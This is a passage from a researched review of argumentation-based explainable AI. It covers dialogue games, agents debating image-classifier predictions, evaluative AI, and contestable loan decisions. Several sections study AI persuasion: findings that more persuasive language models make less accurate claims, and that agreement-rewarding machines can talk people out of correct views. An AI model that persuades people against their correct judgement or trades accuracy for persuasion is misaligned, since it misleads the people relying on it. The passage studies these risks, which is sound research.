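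The gain in satisfaction is smaller, at 0.63 points, and harder to interpret. One of the three statements was "I would have liked to ask more questions to improve my understanding". Agreement with it suggests dissatisfaction, and the paper doesn't state whether the ratings for this item were reversed before being combined with the others.

Because the researchers wrote the questions in advance, the study doesn't test whether people can put their own objections into words, or whether a machine can interpret them. People with less education or no bonus to earn might also stop sooner. The researchers also didn't ask whether participants agreed with Roomie, so the study can't show that people came to understand a decision they still rejected, an outcome that distinguishes this framework from the AX.

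### Other explanatory dialogue games

DR-Arg is a dialogue game, a set of rules for which moves each speaker may make and when. Other researchers have built such games for explanation and tested them on people, but to answer different questions. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, derived their rules from transcripts of 398 explanation dialogues. They compared the rules with 101 dialogues between 14 participants and an artificial agent, and found a close match. This is evidence that the rules resemble how people talk, but it doesn't show that people learn more by following them. Stepin, Catala and Alonso-Moral (2024), in *A proof of concept on dialogue games for explainable artificial intelligence*, designed a game in which a rule-based classifier explains its output to a user. They used a human evaluation to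 study how the game handles the variety of possible explanations.

In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025), all the players are artificial agents. They produce a recommendation and a sequence of explanations for it, which a separate dialogue can present to a patient or doctor. The patient or doctor does not take part in the agents' dialogue.

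In their 2026 position paper, Vasileiou and colleagues point out that current benchmarks test isolated tasks, such as finding arguments in a text, and not interactions over several turns. They propose testing whether checking and correcting a machine's arguments takes longer than working alone, whether joint decisions contain fewer errors, and how easily people can find and fix mistakes. The Roomie study measured none of these. The position paper also calls for systems that can change their decision when the user objects, which the machine in DR-Arg can't do. For example, if a doctor added that a patient has a contraindication, such a system would reconsider the drug it had recommended.

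### Learning what the listener believes

DR-Arg lets the user ask about whatever she doesn't know, so the machine doesn't need a model of her beliefs. But it doesn't adapt its arguments to her, and if it has several, it gives the shortest. A counterfactual agent in an AX chooses more carefully by predicting the listener's reaction, but it uses its own base scores to do so.

A model of the listener could correct such predictions. In the earlier variation of the film example, the user gave the reviewers' complaints 0.1 and wrongly chose her friend's opinion over the lead actor's award. If she had known the machine gave the complaints 0.6, she would have predicted an effect of 0.072 from her friend's opinion and 0.24 from the award, and correctly chosen the award.

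Researchers on persuasion have worked on this problem for more than a decade. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) summarises several approaches. In 2013, Tjitze Rienstra and colleagues proposed a probabilistic model of which arguments an opponent knows, to help an agent choose its next move. That year, Christos Hadjinikolis and colleagues used records of earlier dialogues to predict an opponent's arguments. Anthony Hunter represented a listener's beliefs as probabilities that change during a dialogue.

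Planning researchers have also tried to learn the listener's model from data. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) trained a decision tree on 38 people's judgements to predict which of a robot's actions they would find inexplicable. Its average cross-validation score was 0.935. The tree predicted that a user who heard that fragile boxes need inspection at a certain station would work out that the robot's box was fragile, so the robot did not need to say so.

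Tang and colleagues' own method, Persona, gives a probability to every combination of beliefs that the user might hold. Suppose there are eight combinations, all equally likely at 0.125. The machine gives an argument that fits two of them, and the user rates her confidence in it at 0.6. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, so Persona converts her rating, to 0.67 in the paper's example. The two combinations that fit the argument share the 0.67, at 0.335 each, and the other six get 0.055 each. Persona uses each user's earlier answers to choose the two settings that control the conversion.

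To test Persona, the researchers asked participants to discuss with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue, Luminara Gardens, would suit a company event. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, chose one of three counterarguments and ranked four views of the venue. The analysis covered 184 people. Persona predicted their rankings significantly better than two of Hunter's methods in every round tested. It predicted the fourth-round rankings best when it had learnt from all three earlier rounds.

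The personal settings contributed less. A simpler version of Persona without the conversion did significantly worse at predicting the rankings in rounds two to four, but not in round five. The two versions did not differ significantly in predicting how participants ranked individual arguments.

Persona also needs users to rate their confidence in every argument, whereas agents in an AX share only their stance on e. A designer could add such ratings to an exchange, but this would mean more work for the user. The next step is to use the learnt model to choose more persuasive arguments, which Tang and colleagues leave to future work.

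## Two agents debating an image classifier's prediction

In the exchanges described so far, one side is the person who wants the explanation, or a program that stands in for her. To explain why an image classifier labelled a photo as a cat, Kori and colleagues instead have two artificial agents debate the label, and a viewer reads the debate. The proponent argues for the class the classifier predicted, and the opponent argues for the class it ranked second, such as dog.

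Most explanations of image classifiers are heatmaps, which colour the regions that contributed to the prediction. A debate can also show which regions supported another class. Kori and colleagues had to change one rule of the AX to allow such debates.

### When one side's attack is the other's support

Unlike an AX, a free argumentative exchange (FAX) does not require shared relations. An agent must still learn every relation the other contributes, but it can record an attack as a support or vice versa. A FAX has no base scores and no neutral stance.

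In the paper's pizzeria example, a score of 0.6 or more counts as positive. The first agent, who likes pineapple, knows that the pizzeria is highly recommended and scores the visit at 0.75. The second agent objects to the pineapple and scores the visit at 0.25. The agents take turns presenting their arguments, and the second accepts the recommendation as a supporting argument.

The paper doesn't give the later scores. But its starting scores are the ones that DF-QuAD would give if every argument had a base score of 0.5, so DF-QuAD can fill in the rest:

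| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After the recommendation | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| After the pineapple, if the first agent records an attack | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the pineapple, if the first agent records a support | 0.875 | 0.5 |

If the agents agree that pineapple is a drawback, they both end at 0.5, below the threshold, and eat elsewhere. If they don't agree, the first agent is keener than before and the conflict remains.

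Reinterpretation always works against the speaker in this way, so the free rule makes agreement harder to reach than shared relations would.

It also makes the exchange harder to read. The exchange graph stores each relation as its contributor stated it, so the pineapple appears as an attack. A reader would see one reason for the visit and one against it, but not that the first agent likes pineapple, which is why the two still disagree.

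### Turning an image into arguments

An image classifier works in two stages. The first turns the image into a set of numerical features, and the second uses these features to rank the classes. The features have no names and vary continuously, so agents can't exchange them as arguments directly. Kori and colleagues convert them as follows:

1. The program learns a codebook for each class, which is a fixed list of typical feature patterns. It replaces each feature of an image with the nearest entry in the codebook of the predicted class.
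2. It trains a surrogate, a second classifier that sees only codebook entries. The surrogate learns to imitate the original classifier's predictions, including the wrong ones.
3. It trains one agent per class. Each agent is a recurrent network, which takes in the arguments one at a time and keeps a running memory of the debate. From this memory, the agent picks its next feature out of its own class's codebook and computes its confidence in the predicted class.
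4. For a new image, the agents for the two top-ranked classes take turns to contribute one feature each, and the proponent goes first.

The two agents debate the claim that the image belongs to the predicted class, which is called the explanandum. The proponent contributes supports for it and the opponent contributes attacks. When an agent learns a feature from the other side, it recomputes its confidence. It records the feature as an attack if its confidence falls and as a support otherwise, with the size of the change as the feature's strength. Suppose the opponent points to a patch of fur as evidence for a dog, but the proponent's confidence in "cat" rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The proponent then records the fur as a support with a strength of 0.05.

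Image debates need the free rule because the agents are separate networks, and their training doesn't make them respond to a feature such as a patch of fur in the same way. Kori and colleagues prove that under this rule, learning an attack never raises an agent's confidence and learning a support never lowers it. This is true almost by definition, because the agent labels a feature as an attack or a support only after computing its effect. The same feature could receive the opposite label at another point in the debate, since its effect depends on the features that came before.

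### Agents that earn their reward by not changing their minds

The agents learn which features to pick by trial and error. After each step, the proponent's reward is its own confidence in the predicted class, and the opponent's reward is the negative of its own confidence in that class. A further training objective pushes each agent to argue for its assigned class. An agent therefore scores well by keeping its own position, whether or not it changes the other's.

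The design also creates the initial conflict. If the two agents start with different levels of confidence, the designer can set the threshold for a positive stance between those levels so that they disagree. In the film example, by contrast, the user and the machine disagreed because they knew different things about the film.

A debate ends when the agents agree or have nothing new to add. To detect the second case, the program measures the average difference between each new feature and the earlier ones, and stops the debate when that difference falls below a set level.

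### Do the debates reflect the classifier?

Kori and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photos, AFHQ (animal faces) and FFHQ (human faces), with two common types of neural network, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. They prepared three versions of each network: a "fair" one trained on correct labels, a "biased" one trained with 10% of the labels randomly switched, and a "random" one with no training.

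They compared the debates with four standard methods: Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, LIME and a version of SHAP. Correctness is the share of images for which the surrogate gives the true label. Completeness is the share for which the surrogate, using only the features from the debate, gives the same answer as the original classifier. These are the results for DenseNet-121:

| Photos and training | Classifier's accuracy | Correctness, best baseline | Correctness, FAX | Completeness, best baseline | Completeness, FAX |
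|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, fair | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| FFHQ, biased | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| FFHQ, random | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| AFHQ, fair | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| AFHQ, biased | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| AFHQ, random | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The debates beat every baseline on completeness, and on correctness in all but one setting. But the paper defines both measures in terms of a surrogate trained to reproduce the classifier's predictions. The baselines only mark regions of an image, so the comparison probably favours the debates.

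The correctness figures also suggest that the surrogate did not imitate the classifier faithfully. The biased FFHQ classifier was right for 61% of images and its surrogate for 91%, so if both figures use the same test labels, the two gave different answers for at least 30% of images. With the fair ResNet-18 on AFHQ, the classifier was right for 95% of images and the surrogate for only 77%. Yet completeness was 1.00 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, so the surrogate apparently imitated the classifier better with the features from a debate than with the full set.

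One possible explanation is that the debate's set-up reveals the prediction. The classifier's ranking determines which two agents take part and which is the proponent, and each agent uses its own class's codebook. A surrogate that recognised the proponent's codebook could identify the predicted class without any information about the image. To test this, researchers could assign the two roles at random and measure whether completeness falls.

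### Why agreement counts as a warning sign

Two further measures describe the debate itself. Consensus is the share of test images for which both agents end with the same class. The persuasion rate is the share for which the opponent ends with the class that the proponent started with. Both measures include all debates, whereas the persuasion rate in the 2023 simulations included only resolved exchanges.

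| Photos and network | Consensus: fair | Consensus: biased | Consensus: random | Persuasion: fair | Persuasion: biased | Persuasion: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFHQ, DenseNet-121 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| FFHQ, DenseNet-121 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| AFHQ, ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| FFHQ, ResNet-18 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

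In the 2023 simulations, a higher resolution rate counted as success. Here Kori and colleagues treat high consensus as a sign of a problem with the features. Each codebook should contain patterns specific to one class, and training rewards the agents for disagreeing. If they agree anyway, information about one class has probably leaked into the other's codebook. Wrong labels should cause such leakage. If some dogs in the training data are labeled "cat", the codebook for cats will contain patterns typical of dogs, and the agents will be less able to distinguish the two classes.

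The comparison between fair and biased classifiers fits this explanation. Consensus is higher for the biased classifier in all four rows. With ResNet-18 on human faces, it is 0.90 for the biased classifier and 0.31 for the fair one.

Consensus could also be high for the harmless reason that the photos are easy to classify. If a photo clearly shows a cat, the opponent has little evidence for a dog, and its confidence in "cat" could rise even if the codebooks didn't overlap. To distinguish these causes, researchers would have to measure the overlap between the codebooks or check whether the agents agree mainly on easy photos. They could also count how often an agent records the other's attack as a support. The paper doesn't report this count, although reinterpretation is its main change to the AX.

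The paper concludes that consensus and persuasion between the agents are both lower for the random, "uncertain" classifiers than for the trained ones. But consensus is higher for the random classifier than for the fair one in two of the four rows, and persuasion is higher in three.

In all four random settings, the persuasion rate also exceeds the consensus rate. This is possible because a debate counts as successful persuasion when the opponent adopts the proponent's original class, even if the proponent has abandoned it. With DenseNet-121 on animal faces, the persuasion rate is 0.77 and the consensus rate is 0.26, so at least 51% of those debates counted as persuasion even though the agents still disagreed.

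### The earlier visual debates

Consensus has the opposite meaning in the method that FAXs adapt. Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates*, borrowed the idea of a debate about an image from AI safety research, where Irving, Christiano and Amodei had demonstrated it on handwritten digits. In the 2022 paper's illustration, one player points to a cat's pointy ears and the other replies that its fur could belong to a dog. The first then points to the eyes, and the second to the forehead and nose.

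These debates were zero-sum, so whatever one player gained, the other lost. Each debate had a fixed length, which was 4, 6 or 10 steps in the experiments. Both players first trained to support the classifier's decision, then learnt to oppose each other. The experiments used simple shapes, handwritten digits and animal faces. Depending on the setting, the two players chose different features roughly 40% to 60% of the time.

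*Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* interprets high consensus on the classifier's prediction as a sign that the classifier's features are unambiguous, and low consensus as a sign that the classifier is uncertain. When the classifier was accurate, consensus tended to rise with the length of the debate, except for DenseNet on animal faces. This interpretation of consensus makes more sense for the earlier design, because all the classes shared one codebook and so there was no leakage between codebooks. The 2025 paper seems to return to it in its conclusion about "uncertain" models, so it is unclear whether a consensus of 0.9 indicates unambiguous features or a problem with the codebooks.

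The names of the other measures changed too. Completeness in the 2022 paper is close to correctness in the 2025 paper, and faithfulness in the 2022 paper is close to completeness in the 2025 paper, so figures with the same name aren't comparable.

### What the viewer has to work out alone

In a FAX about an image, every feature bears directly on the prediction. The opponent can add a reason for "dog", but it can't reply that the pointy ears are a fold in a blanket. In the film example, the friend's opinion mattered because it weakened the complaint about the plot. These debates have no arguments that weaken other arguments, so they are close to two lists of features that the agents take turns writing. Kori and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy of concepts could allow more interesting interactions.

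The person who receives the explanation also can't take part in the debate. If she thinks the classifier relied on the collar instead of the cat, she can't argue the point, just as she couldn't with a heatmap.

She also has to interpret the arguments. A codebook entry is a pattern of numbers, which the program displays as a highlighted region of the photo. A region around the eye might stand for the eye's shape or colour, or for the fur next to it. In the 2022 debates, regions sometimes overlapped even when the players had chosen different features, so two opposing arguments could look the same. Kori and colleagues hope that experts can attach meanings to the features. They don't report testing whether people understand the debates.

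*Interpretable Image Classification Through an Argumentative Dialog Between Encoders* (Thauvin, Herbin and colleagues, 2024) describes two agents that argue in words and have different information. One compares a photo with similar labelled examples, and the other detects attributes such as a black head. In a simulated debate about an albatross, the first agent proposes the species Laysan because the photo resembles a Laysan example. The second objects that the bird in the photo has an orange beak and the one in the example doesn't. The first replies that similar birds don't have orange beaks either. The program then counts the arguments. Laysan wins with three for and one against, while the rival species, Sooty, has one of each.

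The dispute about the beak is useful even though it doesn't decide the label. A Laysan albatross has a yellow beak, so the attribute detector may be confusing yellow with orange, which a developer could correct. But for the agents to argue about attributes, someone has to supply the vocabulary of attributes and label the examples with them.

### From patches to objects

Some of the researchers behind the image debates have since moved away from codebooks. De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025), who include Kori and Toni, state in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* that debate-based explanations often lack clear concepts that people can interpret. Their program first separates an image into objects and labels each one's shape, colour, size and material. Past images then serve as arguments. An image attacks a less exceptional one with a different label, and the new image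 attacks every past image that is irrelevant to it. An exception can therefore have its own exceptions, which gives the graph more than one level.

*Deep Arguing* (2026) applies a similar idea to small photos of everyday things, using a learned graph of past cases. To explain why a photo is classified as a ship and not a truck, the program shows the past ships and trucks and how they attack one another. In this example, all but one of the trucks are treated as irrelevant to the new photo. A viewer can recognise a truck more easily than a codebook entry, but she still has to guess why the model treats it as irrelevant.

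In *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration*, Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025), including Kori and Toni, criticise the earlier debates for relying on a surrogate. In their system, OCEAN, the debate itself produces the prediction. Two agents take turns selecting objects from the image, and each predicts the class only from the objects selected so far. They share a reward for confidence in the true class, so they cooperate. In the main version, they stop when both name the same class with more than 70% confidence. The explanation and the prediction therefore come from the same model, but the part of each agent that selects objects sees the whole image and might learn to signal the class through its choices.

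In a survey, participants tried to guess OCEAN's prediction from its explanation and then rated the explanation. The average rating was 4.5 out of 5, against 4.0 for LIME and 3.8 for Grad-CAM. The images were artificial scenes of simple objects, and Teoh and colleagues warn that the advantage may not carry over to real photos.

OCEAN's agents almost always agree, even when they are wrong. In one three-class set of scenes, they agreed on 97.9% of images with the same misleading cues as the training data, and 78.5% of the predictions were correct. On images without those cues, they still agreed on 97.1%, but accuracy fell to 52.6%. The agents therefore agreed on a wrong answer for at least 44% of these images. A standard classifier that used the same kind of object features classified 85.6% of them correctly.

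Debates between vision-language models, which process both images and text, include some precautions against this. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), two models defend assigned answers to a question about an image, and a judge who can't see the image evaluates their arguments, so the outcome doesn't depend on the debaters agreeing. *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) instructs each agent not to follow the others blindly and requires the judge to examine the image itself, treating the debate only as supplementary evidence.

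## Whether an explanation should aim at agreement

The resolution and persuasion rates reward a machine for reaching agreement, whether or not its prediction is right. The machine scores as well for talking someone out of a correct view as for correcting a mistake, and a machine that argues better will do both more often.

A rough calculation from the simulated exchanges shows how much this could matter. Suppose the machine is right in 70% of disputes, and that being right doesn't make either side more persuasive. The counterfactual machine persuaded the human in 20.1% of exchanges and was persuaded by the human in 28.3%. The two sides would agree on the right answer in 0.7 × 20.1 + 0.3 × 28.3 = 22.6% of exchanges, and on the wrong one in 25.8%. For the credulous greedy machine, which had the highest resolution rate, they would agree on the right answer in 21.2% and on the wrong one in 34.3%.

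Rago and colleagues could answer that an exchange doesn't have to end in agreement. In their framework, an unresolved exchange can still be a good explanation if it contains reasons on both sides, and the machine can be the one that changes its position. But they also describe the agents' choices as attempts at persuasion, and they put resolving the conflict ahead of keeping the exchange short. A machine that gives way helps only if it does so mainly when it is wrong. In the calculation above, the machine is right in most disputes, so it mostly gives way when it is right.

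The defence therefore needs a further assumption: that the side with the truth usually has the better arguments, and that listeners can tell.

### Whether accurate arguments persuade better

Experiments on political persuasion give some reason to doubt that listeners can tell whether an argument is accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, in which 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.4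 points. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with human experts in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it in a text chat with a human or an AI, without being told which. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

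| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The changes are relative to people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.)

Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Such a change from opposition to support is the kind that resolves an AX. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

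The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations, and the limit changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims.

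Accuracy seems to have mattered little to the listeners. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (0.05).

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. But a doctor or loan officer might make a decision straight after the conversation, before the effect has faded.

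### From free text to argument graphs

These experiments didn't involve argument graphs, and some of the differences favour the AX. The topics were political questions, many of which have no agreed answer, whereas a prediction that someone will default turns out true or false. The language models could also produce new claims at will, but a truthful agent in an AX has a finite stock of relations, which an auditor with access to its private graph could check in advance. Greedy and counterfactual agents also contribute only one relation per turn, which is similar to the cap that removed the AI's lead.

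Many weak arguments can still outweigh a strong one in a graph. Under DF-QuAD, ten attackers of strength 0.2 combine to 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, enough to outweigh a supporter of strength 0.8. An unrestricted machine could therefore prevail over a person with one good argument by adding many weak ones.

The finding about accuracy probably carries over best, because it concerns the listener. In the terms of an AX, people gave learnt arguments base scores that hardly depended on whether the arguments were true, so whoever builds the machine's graph has to keep false arguments out. If a language model generates the graph or puts its arguments into fluent prose, someone has to check the result again.

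### Evidence without a recommendation

Alternatively, the machine could stop arguing for its own answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks the reader to imagine two friends. Bluster always says which decision is right and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you the evidence for and against that option and any others you raise, but never gives an answer. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, although the names make Prudence sound better.

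Miller argues that most explainable AI gives reasons for its own recommendation and against the alternatives. People then tend to rely on the machine too much and accept its mistakes, or too little and reject good advice. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses which hypotheses to consider and makes the final decision. In his example, a program examines a photo of a skin lesion and narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the program lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent colour change as evidence against.

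An AX would allow a machine to present both sides in this way, although in all three simulated behaviours the machine argues for only one. A study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites suggests that one-sided challenges can still be useful. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did little better. Those who settled on an answer early and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. A machine could supply that evidence by disputing a person's first answer, but in an AX it does so only when it disagrees.

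In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of evaluative AI on people. Their method, Weight of Evidence, scores each piece of evidence by whether it favours a hypothesis and how strongly. In its standard form, the score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Participants made more accurate decisions with this method than with a recommendation or an explanation alone, and relied on the machine less. However, they under-relied on it slightly more than those who received a recommendation, so some lost the benefit of correct advice.

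The method also takes more effort. Miller cites experiments in which people had to think before seeing a machine's recommendation. This slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked it least. He recommends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions, where an accountable person has time to explore the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) likewise says it better suits fields such as medicine and law, but notes that decision makers may prefer simple recommendations.

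### Ranking hypotheses with an argument graph

In August 2026, several of the researchers behind the AX joined Miller to give evaluative AI a formal basis. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, treat it as a ranking problem with six ingredients:

- a set of hypotheses, H;
- a set of pieces of evidence, E;
- two relations, pro and con, which can link evidence to hypotheses, evidence to other evidence, and hypotheses to other hypotheses;
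- an initial weight from 0 to 1 for each hypothesis and piece of evidence, written τ;
- a weight from 0 to 1 for each relation, written w.

The task is to rank the hypotheses by plausibility, with ties allowed. To do this, Yin and colleagues build a weighted QBAF in which hypotheses and evidence become arguments, pro and con relations become supports and attacks, and initial weights become base scores. The hypotheses' strengths then determine the ranking.

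In the medical example, symptoms bear on diagnoses, and diagnoses bear on treatments. Antivirals and antibiotics each score 0.40, and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. All three scores are below the neutral value of 0.5, so a machine in an argumentative exchange (AX) would have a negative stance on every treatment. The doctor can see from the ranking which option has the best case, but not whether any of them is good enough.

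Yin and colleagues prefer argumentation to Weight of Evidence for several reasons. In an argumentation graph, a diagnosis can be both a hypothesis about the symptoms and evidence for a treatment, and users can follow the path from symptom to treatment. The graph also produces the ranking, so an explanation drawn from it is faithful to the calculation. Users can dispute a weight or add evidence, and several agents with different expertise could combine their graphs or debate them in an AX.

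The paper proposes seven principles for such rankings. Four cover how the ranking responds to evidence:

- Monotonicity: more evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its rank.
- Balance: evidence that cancels out should leave the ranking unchanged.
- Equivalence: hypotheses with the same evidence should rank equally.
- Dominance: if the evidence against two hypotheses is equivalent, the one with more or stronger evidence in its favour should not rank lower.

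The other three are robustness to small changes, explainability and contestability. According to the paper, several existing semantics satisfy the first four, but it is unclear whether any produces robust rankings.

Monotonicity for ranks is too strict when the same evidence supports two hypotheses, which the definitions allow. Suppose DF-QuAD has all relation weights at 1. Pneumonia has a base score of 0.5, a supporter of strength 0.8 and an attacker of strength 0.6, so it scores 0.6. Asthma has a base score of 0.55 and no other evidence. The patient then develops a cough, which supports both diagnoses with a strength of 0.5. Pneumonia rises to 0.65 but asthma rises to 0.775, so new evidence for pneumonia has moved it from first place to second. This is reasonable because the cough raises asthma's score more, but it means a semantics can satisfy monotonicity for strengths and still violate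 it for ranks.

Ranking might also bring back the problem that evaluative AI is meant to solve. Miller warned in 2023 that showing probabilities could make people fixate on the most likely option, much as a recommendation does. Yin and colleagues regard the ranking as the system's preferences, not a final decision, but their position paper includes no experiment on whether users would see the difference. They also assume a correctly built graph and acknowledge that users could manipulate it with misleading evidence. When agents disagree deeply, Yin and colleagues want the system to help people navigate the disagreement instead of forcing a consensus.

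### Decisions that people can challenge

Evaluative AI helps the person making a decision. Someone affected by the decision may instead need a way to challenge it and get an answer. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to contest decisions made solely by automated processes, but it doesn't specify a procedure. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal dialogue between the affected person and a representative of the organisation that uses the system.

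They distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. A bank might explain that its model refused a loan partly because of the applicant's age. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to show that it complies with the law and the bank's own policy, for example because the loan would run past the applicant's retirement. An appeal can challenge the input data, the algorithm or the outcome, on grounds such as a factual error, a misapplied rule, unfairness, or a similar case with a different result.

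The dialogue uses three kinds of argument:

1. A supposition states a conclusion without evidence, such as "your loan should be rejected". The applicant can dispute it just by asserting the opposite, which forces the representative to give a reason.
2. An association derives a conclusion from premises. The applicant can offer a stronger argument for the opposite conclusion or dispute a premise.
3. A perception cites the system's input, such as an identity card. It is the strongest kind, but the applicant can still object that the input is wrong or that the system misread it.

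The paper's examples combine into a short appeal. The representative says that the applicant can't have a youth loan because she is over 18. She replies that she qualifies because she is under 25 and unemployed. The representative answers that her identity card gives her age as 26. If she can't show that this is a mistake, her appeal fails. If instead the representative runs out of sufficiently strong arguments, the appeal succeeds, and the organisation may then be obliged to act.

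This procedure places more of the burden on the machine's side than an AX does, because the bank must give a reason even if the user only says that she disagrees. In an AX, saying only that would contribute nothing. The rules of the appeal, rather than the parties' private judgements, also determine which argument is stronger, so the bank can lose without being persuaded. But an automated version would require the institution to list in advance which arguments and evidence it accepts, and a bank could write that list in its own favour. Dignum and colleagues suggest that people should be able to contest the list too.

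Francesco Leofante and colleagues also argued in 2024 that computational argumentation is ideally suited to contestability, and Christodoulos Ioannou and Loizos Michael have built a prototype automated arbitrator for such dialogues. Yin and colleagues point to methods that calculate what changes in weight would give a hypothesis a desired strength. A loan applicant could use these to find out how far the weight of her missed payments would have to fall for the bank to approve her loan. She would still need a reason why it should fall, such as one of the grounds for appeal in Dignum and colleagues' proposal.

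### One loan under three aims

Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant won't repay a loan, but the loan officer thinks she will. The explanandum e is that she would repay, and both sides give it a base score of 0.5. Four arguments bear on it:

- s: she has a steady salary. (Supports e, base score 0.5.)
- m: she missed three payments last year. (Attacks e, base score 0.8.)
- r: she says that the missed payments weren't hers. (Attacks m, base score 0.7, known only to the officer.)
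- v: the name on the payment record matches hers. (Supports m, base score 0.5, known only to the machine.)

Under DF-QuAD, e is 0.3 for the machine and 0.63 for the officer. In one version of the case, the machine is right because the missed payments were hers and she would default. In another, it is wrong because they belong to another customer with the same name and she would repay.

| Aim | Machine right | Machine wrong |
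|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The officer drops his mistaken view | The officer drops his correct view |
| Evaluation | The officer sees both sides, and may still approve a bad loan | The officer sees both sides, and may notice that only the name matches |
| Contestation | The bank proves that the record is hers, and her appeal fails | The bank can't prove it, and her appeal succeeds |

If the aim is agreement, the machine first cites the missed payments, and the officer replies that she denies them. A machine that gives learnt arguments a base score of 0.5 moves only to 0.35. It then points out that the name matches. If the officer also gives this argument 0.5, his score falls to 0.43 and the exchange is resolved. The name matches in both versions, so even a machine that cites only true evidence that supports the record can persuade the officer to abandon a correct view. A credulous machine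 would instead move to 0.55 after receiving her denial and change its prediction in both versions, correcting an error in one but abandoning a correct prediction in the other.

An evaluative system would show the officer all four arguments at once. With the base scores above, it would score repayment at 0.43 and default at 0.57 in both versions, so the ranking alone wouldn't help him. Seeing her denial next to the matching name, with no recommendation to accept, might lead him to check the date of birth on the record, but only if he has time and thinks of it.

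Contestation gives different results in the two versions because the bank has to support its claim with evidence from outside the graph. If the date of birth on the record isn't hers, the bank has no stronger argument left. An officer in an AX who knew the date of birth could make the same point, but an AX doesn't require anyone to look it up. The applicant also has to know that the missed payments counted against her and be willing to appeal.

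Even a fair appeal tests whether a decision is permissible, not whether the prediction is correct. If the model correctly predicted from a loan applicant's age that she would default, she could win her appeal and then fail to repay. If it wrongly predicted that she would repay, she would have no reason to contest the decision, so the bank would have to find the error through an audit.
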